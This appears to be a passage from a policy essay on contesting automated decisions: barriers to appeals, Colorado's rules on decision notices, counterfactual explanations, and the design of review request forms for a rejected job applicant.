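Patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups had trouble even after they made contact. One woman said staff transferred her back and forth, and then nobody returned her voicemails for days. A man whose wife had cancer asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers.

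These accounts help explain the gap between the 84% who did something and the 15% who filed a formal appeal. Many people who object contact someone, but the organisation doesn't count a phone call or a complaint to the doctor as an appeal. It could reach some of them without further advertising the right if its staff treated "this is wrong, please look again" as a request for review wherever it arrived.

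Clearer notices can also help. Connecticut began requiring insurers to put a prominent, plain-language notice about the state's consumer assistance office on the front page of every denial, and Pollitz and colleagues report that referrals to the office rose. They do not say by how much, and a referral for help is not an appeal. But insurers already had to include the office's contact details in their denials, so the increase probably came from the notice's position and wording.

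### Compliance costs

A person who finds the right channel still needs time to use it. TechTarget reported that in the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 survey, 23% of people who did not challenge a coverage denial said they did not have the time. One man in the later focus groups did not want to pay for a lab test, but did so because he was busy and worried about his credit record. Waiting for an answer is a further burden, as nearly 80% of people who had received an answer to a prior authorisation appeal had waited two weeks or longer.

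Few researchers have followed a request for human review from start to finish. Several have followed requests under the GDPR's right of access, which lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. Jakobi, Pins and colleagues (2022), in *Finding, getting and understanding*, divided the process into five phases: finding the way to make a request, proving one's identity, making the request, getting access to the data, and using it. They had 59 participants go through the process and rate each phase, which produced 422 sets of data on 139 organisations. They found several links between the design of the process and participants' satisfaction with it.

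In this model, the identity check comes before the request. If a review process follows the same order, people could give up before they have said what was wrong with the decision.

*Human-GDPR Interaction* (Bowyer, Holt and colleagues, 2022) studied fewer people more closely. Ten participants sent 41 access requests to 28 organisations, including Facebook, Tesco and a local transport operator. The researchers explained the law to them, went through the companies' privacy policies with them and prepared the emails from a tested template. They then interviewed the participants about the responses.

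Some participants got stuck before sending a request because they could not find a way to email the company. When companies did reply, the responses were incomplete or low-quality, and participants struggled to make sense of the data. They mostly did not achieve what they had hoped to, and they ended up trusting the organisations less and feeling no more powerful, although the more open companies earned some trust.

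The researchers recruited participants aged 20 to 40 through their university contacts. With so much coaching, the participants probably found the process easier than most people would, at least until the reply arrived.

The replies may not have become much easier to use since. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, audited the data packages that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide under the right of access. They found inconsistent practices, doubtful reliability and files that users struggled to understand. Such files are of little use to someone planning to contest a decision.

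Another compliance cost is gathering evidence, which someone else often holds. A patient may need a letter from a doctor explaining why a treatment is necessary, as the man whose wife had cancer did. The insurer agreed to pay for part of her genetic testing after the oncologist sent more information. KFF suggests that missing paperwork may account for some of the reversals in Medicare Advantage. If so, insurers could have avoided those appeals by asking for the documents the first time.

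The demand for evidence can also keep growing. Anderson and colleagues describe a Facebook user from a country where English is not the main language. Facebook doubted that her name was real and asked for identification. She sent it, then sent two more forms of identification when Facebook asked for them, but she never got her account back.

The applicant needs only a payslip or a reference from her earlier employer to prove the missing eleven months. But she has no reason to look for either until the company tells her that it recorded four months, so her difficulty with evidence is a learning cost.

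### Psychological costs

In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, the most common reason for not appealing a prior authorisation refusal was doubt that it would make a difference, which AJMC reported was given by 43% of those who did not appeal. West found the same attitude among the 245 users who had not appealed, some of whom thought they would get no response.

Those users had good reason to be pessimistic. In the reports that Anderson and colleagues collected, almost fifty people had appealed and heard nothing, and only four got their content or account back. One user compared the process to "speaking into a void". These people chose to report a bad experience to a campaign website, so the success rate for all users may have been higher. Unanswered requests can also deter people who have never made one, because disappointed users talk to others.

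Patients who expect to lose may be too pessimistic, at least about prior authorisation. Insurers and outside reviewers reverse many of the refusals that people appeal. In the first six months of Pennsylvania's independent review programme, reviewers overturned 104 of 194 insurance denials, according to WHYY's *Most U.S. adults don’t know they can fight insurance denials*. The people who appealed may have had unusually good cases, so a hesitant patient's chance of success may be lower.

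An appeal button alone may not persuade people that anyone will listen. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Participants used their appeals to object to the decision, the use of automation, the inconsistency of the system and the aims of moderation.

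This result suggests that a form alone can't repair a lack of trust, and that people may need to see evidence that earlier requests succeeded. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether a better design would lead more people to appeal. An appeal may still help someone who received a wrong decision.

Fear of consequences is harder to measure. One of Bowyer's participants dropped a train company from the study to avoid affecting an open customer support matter. Some patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups said that while they waited for their insurer to decide an appeal, their healthcare provider threatened to send their overdue bills to debt collectors. Pausing collection during the review would have removed this risk of appealing.

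Workers have more to fear, since the organisation that reviews their complaint also controls their shifts, their pay or their next contract. A courier who expects to lose work if he complains may accept a wrong decision about a single delivery. The surveys of patients and social media users cannot show how common this is, because insurers and platforms are not usually their employers. The lack of figures does not mean the problem is rare, since employees who are afraid to ask for a review are unlikely to admit it in a survey run by their employer.

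Some people distrust the request process itself. One Facebook user refused to send identification because he thought the company had contempt for privacy. Facebook let users cover irrelevant parts of a document, but Anderson and colleagues note that some users may not have known this or may not have found it reassuring enough.

People who give up on the official route sometimes turn to another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people or groups challenged an AI system. It describes how affected communities turn to complaints, lawsuits, media coverage and public campaigns when cooperative routes fail or do not exist. The study selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so it cannot show how often this happens. Most rejected job applicants have no campaign or lawyer and probably just apply elsewhere.

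### Does effort screen out weak requests?

An organisation might reasonably want a review request to take some effort. Reviews take staff time, and a person who won't spend ten minutes on a form may not have much of a case. The classic version of this argument is in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), where the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an ordeal, such as a queue or a tedious procedure, can direct public benefits towards the people who need them most. The ordeal is wasteful in itself, but people with little need will decide that the benefit is not worth the trouble, which leaves more money for the others.

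In this argument, a person will ask for a human review if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is their estimate of the chance that the review will succeed, *V* is the value of success to them, and *c* is the burden of asking. Raising *c* deters the people with the lowest *p* × *V*. If everyone judges their chances accurately and faces the same burden, the requests that disappear are those with the least expected benefit.

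Neither condition is likely to hold here. Suppose two rejected applicants each value an interview at $500. One has an error in her record and would have an 80% chance of winning a review. She does not know about the error, so she puts her chance at 5%, and a review seems worth $25 to her. The other has an accurate record and almost no case, but he is confident and puts his chance at 40%, so a review seems worth $200 to him. If the request form takes $50 worth of time to fill out, only the applicant with the weak case will ask for a review.

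The form for requesting a review is harder to complete for someone who is ill, reads the language poorly, or has only a phone and a short lunch break. An adviser can make it easier for some of these people, but finding one also takes effort.

Research on public benefits is mixed. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo reported an experiment with 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for food assistance but were not receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who also received help with applying. People who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either. This fits the ordeal argument, since the obstacles had mostly deterred people with less need.

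Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found nearly the opposite in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), a study of the closure of government offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly discouraged weak applications, the number of recipients should have fallen by less than applications did. The effects were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

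Their result seems the better guide to human review, because it concerns whether people qualified under the rules. A reviewer must decide whether the applicant has twelve months of experience, which does not depend on her income.

The insurance figures provide a rougher test of whether effort keeps out weak appeals. If it does, the success rate should fall when more people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and KFF reports that insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed refusals each year. The additional appeals therefore do not seem to have been much weaker. However, insurers may have been making more mistakes by 2024, which would have kept the success rate high even if appellants were less careful.

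Comparisons within a single year are less clear. In 2022, patients in traditional Medicare appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment, including wheelchairs, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport, and 26.3% succeeded. One would expect this pattern if the effort of appealing screened out weak cases, although the rules for wheelchairs and ambulances differ in many other ways. Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans had the opposite pattern, with both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%) of the large insurers. However, Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

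In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 survey, 54% of people who had not challenged a billing error were unsure they had the right to. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that this uncertainty was most common among people with low to moderate incomes, those under 50, and Hispanic adults, which is worrying because none of these characteristics makes a bill more likely to be correct.

This uncertainty isn't an ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense either, because a person has to know about an option before deciding that it is too much trouble. Someone who has never heard of the right won't ask for a review, whether their case is strong or weak. So even if the ordeal argument is correct about forms, it doesn't justify hiding the link or leaving the right out of the notice.

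The organisation that decides how much effort a request takes also usually saves money when people give up, and some organisations obstruct requests deliberately. One patient in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups suspected that insurers refuse first and "see whether or not you'll actually fight them on it". An organisation that wants the effort to filter out weak requests can test whether it does by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If errors are as common there as among challenged decisions, the effort is not selecting for strong cases.

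Some of the effort in requesting a review is worth keeping, such as having the applicant say what she thinks is wrong, which takes her a minute and gives the reviewer somewhere to start. But having her retype her employment history doesn't help the reviewer, since the company already has her application.

For some decisions, it may be better to make review automatic, so that nobody has to request it. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace patients have to ask for independent review, and in 2024 they did so for about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. KFF reports that the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that automatic review may also lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine the first appeal more carefully. This might help explain why they reverse more of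 their own decisions than marketplace insurers do.

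## Telling people about the decision and how to challenge it

A challenge begins with the decision notice, which gives the applicant her first chance to find out that the company recorded only four of her fifteen months of experience.

Section 6-1-1704(3) of the Colorado act requires the organisation to give the person, within the thirty days, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. The organisation must explain the rights to correction and human review and how to use them. It must also offer a simple way to ask for more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the tool used.

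This list does not include reasons. The company could tell the applicant that it rejected her after a tool ranked her application, explain her rights, and arguably satisfy the act without mentioning the four months.

The duty to give reasons comes from the attorney general's rules. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required organisations to describe the principal reasons "with specificity". The rules adopted in November may differ in detail. The legislature allowed the attorney general to set standards for describing the tool's role in terms people can understand, and it is hard to describe a tool's role in a rejection without mentioning what counted against the person. This supports the duty even if a business objects that the act itself does not require reasons.

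### From the outcome to the link

The notice should open with the outcome in words that identify the decision. One example in the August draft is "Bank ABC closed your checking account." If the decision cuts or ends something the person already has, such as a scholarship or an energy subsidy, the draft also required the notice to give the date the change takes effect. The person can then see how long they have to act before the harm begins.

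The explanation also covers the role of the AI system and of any people involved. In the draft's example, an employer explains that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The company in the applicant's case would have to say that a tool ranked the applications and a recruiter read only those near the top. If it said only "We use technology to support our recruiters," which is true of almost any large employer, she could not tell that nobody had read her application.

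Contestability reports that Thornhill, in her comment on the October draft, distinguished the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. The applicant's low ranking came from the four recorded months. The company acted on the ranking because its recruiter stopped reading partway down the list. The applicant could object to either, so the company should explain both to her.

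The August draft set extra requirements for some kinds of reason. If an organisation relied on an inference, it had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it relied on a score, it had to disclose the score, such as a tenant's 82 out of 100 for risk of property damage. It also had to say if a single fact had led to automatic denial. If information was missing, it had to specify what it needed, but it did not have to accept that information until the person asked for human review. A notice about a missing licence should therefore tell the person that they can supply the licence by requesting a review.

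A company can only write this part if it knows why the tool produced its output. Under the draft, a company that could not explain this would be breaking the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its supplier could not give the principal reasons for an individual output. It recommends taking one recent rejection and trying to write the notice. Any part the employer cannot fill in is a reason to ask the supplier about it or to stop using the tool.

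The notice itself should include the recorded facts behind the main reason for the decision, because an applicant who assumes her data are correct has no reason to follow a link to check them. A linked page works for background detail. The draft let organisations put the full list of data types and sources on one, as long as the page appeared immediately.

The company must then set out her options. She needs to know that a person will look at her application again if she asks, and that she can correct the record in the same request. The company does not need to explain the difference between correction and review, because the draft required a single mechanism for all her rights under the act. The draft also banned retaliation against people who use these rights, and the company should mention this in the notice because some people stay silent out of fear.

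The act sets no deadline for requesting a review, so the most useful date to give her is the last day on which a request could still lead to an interview. The company should state that date, make clear that she may still ask after it, and give the dates by which it will confirm her request and answer it.

The last part is the link, which should lead straight to the request. The draft also required a postal address or a toll-free number, and anyone who used it had to receive instructions within 24 hours. Its sample link text gives the act's full name and offers instructions on how to "exercise your Consumer Rights" under it. Someone who wants to say "I have more experience than that" may not realise that this link is for her. "Ask a person to review this decision" is shorter and describes what will happen.

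Under the August draft, employers that already send federal notices about background checks could add the Colorado information to them, as creditors can. Fisher Phillips expects some employers to assume that the federal notice is enough and never add the Colorado information. It also warns that employers can combine the notices only if what the supplier provides legally counts as a "consumer report", and many suppliers of AI assessments dispute that theirs do.

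### Two notices for the same rejection

Suppose the company writes to the applicant on 3 March 2027, two days after rejecting her. It might send this:

> Thank you for applying for the Scheduling Coordinator position. After careful consideration, we will not be taking your application further. We use automated technology to support recruitment. We based our decision on employment information. To learn about your rights under the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, please see our privacy notice.

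Or it might send this:

> We have not selected you for an interview for the position of Scheduling Coordinator. We made this decision on 1 March 2027.
>
> An automated tool ranked all the applications, and a recruiter read the ones at the top of the list. Nobody read yours.
>
> The tool ranked you low mainly because it recorded 4 months of relevant experience. The job requires at least 12 months.
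>
> It took the 4 months from the application you sent us on 12 February. It counted your current job (October 2026 to now) and no other job.
>
> If you think this is wrong, you can ask a person to look at your application again. You can see and correct your information in the same place. It is free, and it will not affect any other application you make to us.
>
> Ask by 10 March if you can, so that we can answer before interviews begin on 22 March. You can still ask after that. We will confirm your request within 10 days and answer within 45 days at the latest.
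>
> Ask a person to review this decision: (personal link)
>
> Or call us: (toll-free number)
>
> Find out more about the tool and the data it used: (link)

After reading the first notice, the applicant knows only that something about her employment counted against her, perhaps a gap, a job title or a former employer's reputation. If she objects at all, she will probably write a general defence of her career. After reading the second, she can answer in one sentence that she also worked for another employer from November 2025 to September 2026.

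The second notice could reveal that the tool ignores earlier jobs, even if nobody at the company knew. The company only has to print the entries used to calculate the number, and the applicant will see that those jobs are missing.

The applicant needs both the record and the criterion because an error matters only if correcting it could change the result. Here it could, because the company recorded four months, required twelve, and should have recorded fifteen. If the company disclosed only the four months, she could correct the record but would not know whether the error was the reason she was not interviewed. Knowing only the twelve-month requirement, she would suspect a mistake but might conclude that the company did not consider her earlier job relevant.

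The August draft accepted some reasons that would fail this test. Its examples vary a good deal:

| Reason in the August draft | What the person learns | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Credit score and length of employment" | Two kinds of data | The recorded figures and the required ones |
| A credit score of 580 caused automatic denial | The recorded figure | The score the organisation required |
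| Income above a programme limit of $75,000 | The criterion | The income on record |
| A felony conviction from three years ago caused automatic denial | The record and the rule | Perhaps the court and case number, in case the conviction is someone else's |

The draft treated the vaguest of these, credit score and length of employment, as specific enough. In another example, an employer refuses a software developer a promotion because of her "performance evaluation scores" over six years and her technical assessment score. She cannot tell which year's scores counted against her or how far she fell short. Thornhill's request for reasons specific to the decision would address this, but it is a proposal, and an organisation should not assume that Colorado adopted it. The draft did not stop an organisation from giving more detail than the minimum.

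### Advice for next time and grounds for objecting

The recourse tools that would tell the applicant to gain eight more months of experience mostly rely on counterfactual explanations, which describe how a model's output would change if some inputs were different. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a lender that would have approved a loan if the customer's income had been $5,000 higher. Software often produces these explanations by searching for the smallest change to the person's data that would alter the result.

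Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. They use "contestability" to mean giving people enough information to support a demand that the organisation revoke the decision.

They treat justifying the whole model as a separate matter. An employer might add that independent auditors found its tool 95% accurate. That is useful, but the applicant needs to find out whether the tool was wrong about her.

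Recourse tools can also omit facts a person needs to object to a decision. Designers may limit the advice to things people can change, to keep it practical, so a tool might leave out a conviction from three years ago. But a man whose file contains the conviction of someone with the same name needs to see that entry most.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine when evidence is strong enough to overturn a decision. They begin with an organisation's aim, such as lending to people who will repay, and the risk of error it will accept. Let *x* be a person's true characteristics and *p*(*x*) the real probability that someone with those characteristics repays. The correct decision under the lender's policy is to approve the loan if *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. But the lender has only the recorded data, *r*, and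 a model's estimate of the probability, *m*(*r*), so it approves the loan if *m*(*r*) exceeds *t*. The decision may be wrong because *r* differs from *x*, for example when a file shows four months instead of fifteen, or because the model's estimate is poor.

Some researchers argue that counterfactuals and other standard explanations reveal only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases like the person's. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise a customer's chance of approval. This conflicts with common sense, so the model is probably wrong about some customers like her. But it may still be right about her, so the bank could reasonably refuse to change its decision if that were the only evidence.

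Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by an organisation's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. The first is incorrect data that would change the outcome once corrected. The second is evidence the organisation neglected that would override the decision. The third is predictive multiplicity, which means that other equally well-supported models give conflicting predictions about the person.

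A good notice can help people spot wrong data by showing the recorded values, and notice missing information by listing what the tool considered. A notice cannot equip a rejected applicant to build alternative models, so the organisation or its supplier would have to check for predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give the same person different decisions.

Their argument against counterfactuals is weaker when the explanation includes the recorded data. The counterfactual "With 12 months of experience instead of the 4 on your record, you would have ranked higher" would be enough for the applicant. She knows how long she has worked, so she doesn't need common sense about how a model should treat similar people. However, many counterfactuals leave out the recorded figure, which is the part that helps her.

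Huang and Grote claim, more cautiously, that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data, which seems right. The smallest change that would alter the decision may not involve the wrong entry. Suppose the applicant's file also correctly showed that she lacked a certificate, and either the certificate or the extra months would have got her an interview. The software might mention only the certificate, and she would not hear about the months.

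They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. The applicant could enter fifteen months and see whether she moved up the list. This could help when a model combines many factors and has no simple threshold, but she would still need a reason to test the number of months. It would work best alongside a notice containing the recorded data.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold an organisation to its own standards and deliberately set aside objections to those standards, so their approach does not help someone who thinks the twelve-month requirement is senseless. It also works better for checkable facts than for predictions. The company can confirm that the applicant has fifteen months of experience, but if it never hires her, it will not find out whether she would have been good at the job. When a decision rests on a prediction like that, it is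 most useful to disclose the specific facts behind it.

For a simple criterion, giving applicants the recorded and required values can help them see how to meet the requirement or spot an error. An applicant who has four months can see from "4 months recorded, 12 required" that he needs eight more, and one who has fifteen can see that the company has made a mistake.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

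EU law is more favourable to counterfactuals. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The GDPR's right of access lets a person subject to such a decision obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The court held that the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

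The suggested explanation is essentially a counterfactual, and the two 2026 papers give good reasons to doubt that one would be enough for someone who suspects an error. But the court also said that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. To serve that purpose, an organisation should include in its explanation the values it had on file. The right of access also covers those data, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have some legal rights to the kinds of evidence their paper describes.

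The ruling concerns explanations that people request, so it does not require an organisation to include one in every decision notice. But since the organisation has to be able to produce the explanation anyway, it makes sense to include it in the notice. A person who has to request it separately may wait a month before they can write their objection.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have two main objections to detailed reasons: competitors could learn how a model works, and applicants could learn how to trick it.

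The first objection has some merit when an organisation discloses exact scores. In his comments on the October draft's rules on access requests, Crenshaw warned that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. He wanted organisations to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. For example, a scoring formula that adds up ten weighted inputs and a constant has eleven unknowns, so eleven people who pooled their exact inputs and scores could in principle work it out.

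But the applicant does not need the formula or her score. She needs the four months and the twelve-month requirement. Neither is much of a secret, since the four months came from her own application and most employers would put the requirement in the job advertisement. If the company replaced the score with only a list of data categories, as Crenshaw proposed, she would again be told just "employment information". A reasonable compromise is to let a company withhold an exact score where there is a real risk of copying, but not the recorded facts or the criterion that decided the case.

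Crenshaw also objected to the duty to name each source of data, such as a particular broker or court. He argued that the act's requirement to disclose categories would be pointless if organisations had to name every source. This is unconvincing because the act lists "types, categories, and sources" of data. "Employment history" is a category and a named background-check company is a source, and a person correcting an error may need both. He has a better case against presuming that an organisation knows where its supplier's suppliers got their data. An organisation could name its direct source and describe the rest as far as it can, which would at least give the person somewhere to start.

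The Colorado act does not require an organisation to disclose trade secrets, but an organisation that withholds information for this reason must tell the person. EU law provides an independent check. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that an organisation claiming a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Without a similar check, a rejected applicant in Colorado may know that the organisation has withheld something but have no easy way to test whether the withholding was justified.

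The gaming objection depends on what people would do with the information. Someone who learns about the twelve-month requirement and works for eight more months has met it legitimately. Applicants could instead invent a job, but they could already lie about their experience before they saw the notice, and the employer can ask for a payslip. The objection is stronger for a tool that rewards particular words in a CV, since applicants would just add those words. But such a tool is already easy to fool, and keeping quiet about it mainly benefits applicants who have heard the trick elsewhere.

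Fraud detection is different because a precise reason may help a fraudster avoid detection next time. The act does not require explanations that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes. Repeated queries like those Huang and Grote propose would also make the system easier to game, which is a good reason to limit their number.

### Channel, timing and length

The August draft required organisations to give the notice in writing, through the channels they normally used with the person. If they had two ways of reaching the person, such as email and post, they had to use both. The draft also required printed notices to use at least 12-point type and electronic ones to be readable on a phone. The act itself requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English.

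Sending two copies costs more, but it protects people whose email goes to a spam folder or who have moved house. They need that protection because the draft treated a person as notified once the organisation sent the notice to their last known address, whether or not they read it. An organisation that wants people to read its notices should also watch for bounced emails and returned letters.

An unexpected email with a personal link looks like a scam, so it should identify the job and the date of the application, and give a phone number that the person can also find on the company's website. A letter needs a web address short enough to type. Others can see a text message on a locked screen, so it should not contain reasons that involve health, debt or a criminal record. It could just announce that there is a decision and link to the full notice.

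An organisation can also tell people about the tool before making a decision. Colorado requires notice before an organisation uses a covered tool, but a prominent public posting is enough. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's advance notice must contain much more, including the categories of data that affect the output, the role of any human and what happens to people who opt out. An early notice would at least have warned the applicant that a tool might rank her. But it could not have included the reasons for a decision that nobody had made yet, and she would probably not have remembered it weeks later.

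The full notice is usually best sent with the rejection, because the applicant will read that message and the vacancy is still open. Waiting until the thirtieth day mostly benefits the company. If it sends a rejection on 1 March and a separate legal disclosure on 31 March, the applicant may delete the second message unread. A delay of a day or two may be justified so that someone can check that the stated reasons match the file, since a wrong reason could lead her to look for the wrong evidence.

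The longer notice to the applicant runs to about 200 words, nearly four times the length of the vague one. The extra length makes it harder to read, especially for people who read slowly or in a second language. But the act requires organisations to send only some of the information and lets them supply other details on request, so the tool's version number, its developer and the full list of data sources can go behind a link. Connecticut's front-page notices suggest that position matters as well as content. On a phone, the applicant should be able to see the outcome, the four months, the twelve-month requirement and the review link without scrolling far. If the company needs to make room, it can start by cutting the phrase "after careful consideration", since it was untrue in her case.

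## Designing the request form

The review link in the applicant's notice opens a form where she identifies the decision, chooses what she wants the company to do, says what is wrong and adds any evidence. She then confirms who she is, mentions anything she needs, checks her answers and sends the request. The company already knows which job she applied for and how to reach her, so several of these steps can each take a single tap.

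To decide what to ask, a team can begin with a question protocol, a method suggested by *Question pages* in the British government's GOV.UK Design System. The team lists every question it would like to include, who will use the answer, and for what. It then removes any question whose answer nobody will use. Under a similar test in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an organisation could collect personal data through the form only if it reasonably needed them to authenticate the person or deal with the request. The applicant's date of birth would probably fail this test.

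### One page or many

GOV.UK's current guidance, *Question pages*, recommends starting with one question per page because it helps people understand what they have to do. Earlier guidance left the choice open between one question per page, a single long page, and a single page on which earlier questions collapsed. After more experience of designing services for the public, the GOV.UK designers chose separate pages in *One thing per page* (2015), partly because people with low confidence found them easier.

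Other government guides give similar advice. The Government of Alberta's *Question page* makes one question at a time the default. GovStack's *Asking users for information*, part of a set of international specifications for digital government, recommends the same but allows related questions, such as contact details, to share a page. These guides probably borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

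Separate pages also suit a review form because most people need only some of the questions. The form can skip the evidence page for someone who wants an explanation.

The main objection to using more pages is that they require more taps. In Colorado this could become a legal problem, because the August draft called for a "minimal number of steps" and warned organisations against unnecessary links and actions. A lawyer could count every page as a step. The best defence is to give each page a purpose and show it only when it applies. A single page might suit a very short form, or an adviser who sends in twenty requests a week. *Question pages*, archived guidance from Britain's Ministry of Justice, gives the similar example of grouping questions in an internal service whose users repeat and switch between tasks quickly.

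*Question pages* recommends explaining why the form asks each question and accepting "I do not know" where that is a valid answer. Each page needs a back link, because some people don't trust the browser's back button while entering data. Optional questions should be labelled "optional". GovStack advises against marking compulsory questions with asterisks, because they are not accessible.

### Lessons from an online tribunal

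British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal, decides small claims, condominium disputes and some car accident disputes. People start with its Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous tool where they answer simple questions, find legal information and template letters, and then get the right application form.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and the tribunal received 8,806 applications, or about one for every four uses. The tribunal suggests that many of the other users resolved their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but the tool is anonymous, so the figures do not separate them from people who gave up or used it several times.

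The ratio of applications to uses also varies a great deal by type of dispute. There were about 75 applications per hundred uses for motor injury claims, 28 for small claims and 14 for condominium disputes. In one month of 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal recorded 31 for small claims and 22 for condominium disputes. The type of dispute may therefore affect the ratio more than the quality of the questions does.

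An organisation should be careful about copying the tribunal's self-help stage. The tribunal is neutral between two parties, and it is a good outcome if they settle without it. But a company that offers reading material before its review form steers people away from challenging the company itself. It can put the material beside the form instead, so that nobody has to read it first.

The tribunal's user survey is encouraging but weak evidence. In 2024/2025, 83% of respondents rated its online services as easy or "neither easy nor difficult" to use. Only 487 people replied to about 11,000 invitations, and 71% of respondents had a degree. The tribunal also surveyed only people already in a dispute there, so it missed anyone who gave up before applying.

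The technology can be ordinary. HiiL's *Case study One Stop Shop BC Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) reports that much of the tribunal runs on Microsoft 365 and other everyday software.

Guided legal interviews also translate ordinary language into legal categories. Courts and legal aid groups in the United States build such interviews with software called A2J Author. A person answers plain questions, and the software uses the answers to fill in a legal form. A review form can work the same way. If an applicant writes "you missed my last job", the company's system can record both a correction request and a request for human review without her having to learn either term.

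### Identifying the decision

The first screen can ask for a reference number, or it can show the decision and ask whether it is the right one. Showing the decision is easier for someone who arrives through a personal link, because the link identifies the notice. But anyone who opens the link will see this screen, so it should show only the job title and the date. People who type in a web address from a letter need a short reference number. If they have lost it, the form can accept the job title and a rough date, and staff can find the file.

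The August draft also required the form to have a heading with much the same legal wording as the draft's sample link. If the adopted rules kept the heading, the company can print it as a smaller line above "Ask a person to review this decision".

### Routing the request

On the second screen, people say what they want. They should be able to choose several options and have one submission start several pieces of work. Allowing only one choice would send each request to a single team, but it would lose half of a request like "I have more experience than that, please look again", which needs two teams.

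The routing needs only three questions:

1. Did we make this decision?
   - Yes, or I'm not sure: go to question 2.
   - No: the form names the body that made it, if the organisation knows, and still accepts a message.
2. What would you like us to do? Choose as many as you like.
   - Look at the decision again: start a human review.
   - Correct something about me: start a correction, and a human review as well unless the person says no.
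   - Tell me more about the reasons: send an explanation.
   - I'm not sure: send an explanation and start a human review.
3. Have we already reviewed this decision?
   - No, or I'm not sure: send the request to the teams chosen in question 2.
   - Yes, but I have something new: send the new information to a reviewer.
   - Yes, and I still disagree: show which outside bodies can take a complaint, and how to reach them.

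The company already knows the applicant's answers to the first and third questions, so she sees only the second. The form should list the outside bodies as soon as someone alleges discrimination, because the time limits for legal claims may keep running during an internal review, but it should still let them send the request.

When one submission starts several pieces of work, their order matters. The correction has to be in the file before the reviewer opens it. The person should get an explanation early enough to add to the request after reading it. If time is short, as it is for the applicant, the company can start everything at once and let her add details later.

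Sometimes the wrong information is held by another organisation, such as a background-check company. Under the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, an organisation that did not hold the relevant data had fifteen days to send the person a list of every third party that did. The list had to include the categories of data each third party held and instructions for exercising the person's rights with it. Crenshaw wanted organisations to have forty-five days and to name only their direct source.

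Forty-five days is a long time to wait for one name, particularly since the organisation must already know whom it bought the data from. In either case, the review should go ahead in the meantime. A reviewer can read a court letter clearing someone of an offence without waiting for the background-check company to update its database.

### When the right may not apply

Some people will ask for a review that the law does not require, for example because no AI system was used, the organisation belongs to an exempt sector, or the person lives in a state where the law does not apply. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's act covers insurance and public benefits, while California's rules do not and cover only the provision or denial of a service.

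It is better for the form to accept every request and for staff to check afterwards whether the right applies. Eligibility questions on the form would spare staff some work and spare people a pointless wait, but most of the answers are facts about the organisation and its software, which the person cannot know. An applicant asked whether a tool "materially influenced" her rejection will guess, and a wrong guess could end her request before anyone reads it.

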